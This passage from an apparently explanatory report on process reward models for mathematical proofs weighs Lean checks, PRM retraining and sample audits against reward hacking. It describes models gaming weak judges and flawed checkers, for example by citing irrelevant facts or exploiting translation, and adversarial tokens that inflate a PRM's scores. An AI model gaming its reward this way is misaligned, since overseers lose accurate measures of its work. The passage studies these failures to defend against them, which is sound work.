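| Check a sample | a few hundred translated steps each time | steps like those in the sample | can reveal gaming but not prevent it |

Replacing learned step scores with Lean's own checks is the best choice when the model can write Lean. Kim and Yun's training took less than a day on four graphics cards, and scoring the tactics added almost no computation because Lean was already checking the proofs. If the model writes prose, each step has to be translated into Lean before a prover can search for a proof, and the model may learn to write sentences that the translator turns into something easier to prove.

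Retraining takes more work at the start, but afterwards the PRM can score prose without Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues obtained 10,634 usable proofs from about 17,800 theorems, using about two model calls per theorem. FoVer needs one model call per solution, whereas a typical rollout method needs eight per *step*.

It is unclear whether retraining makes a PRM harder to game, because neither group used its PRM to reward a model that writes solutions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from medical questions. A model trained against a weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while one trained against a stronger judge was still improving when training ended. PRM size may also matter. Tiwari and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to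 0.95 by adding 100 specially chosen tokens, but their best attempt on the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35.

The direction of a PRM's mistakes probably matters too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program can work out exactly which facts determined the decision, so they could compare a flawed checker's reward with the true reward. Training directly on the true reward raised it from 0.731 to 0.871.

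One flawed checker tested only whether the cited facts determined the decision, so the model could cite irrelevant facts without penalty. One explanation cited eight facts when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored explanations too low did less damage, but still did some. When a checker got each fact's status wrong 15% of the time, the true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.

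If the same holds for mathematics, a PRM trained on LeanPRM should be a safer reward than one trained on PRM800K. LeanPRM's wrong labels mostly reject sound steps, whereas the PRM800K copy accepts about three quarters of flawed olympiad proofs. Whether the result carries over is very uncertain, because the experiment used 4-billion-parameter models on a very different task, and the size of the damage varied a lot when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software.

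Their most useful suggestion is to measure, before training, how often a checker scores the worse of two answers higher. For a PRM, an auditor could pair steps that Lean has proved with steps that Lean has refuted, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the refuted step scores higher. That fraction is 1 minus the AUROC. On ProcessBench's human labels, FoVer's Qwen PRM scores the incorrect step higher in about 14% of pairs.

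The auditor should repeat the check on new solutions during training, because the model will start to write steps that differ from those checked beforehand. These checks should concentrate on high-scoring steps, because training encourages them. If Lean proves every one of 300 randomly chosen high-scoring steps, and the translations are faithful, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such steps are invalid. A mathematician will have to read any steps that Lean leaves undecided.
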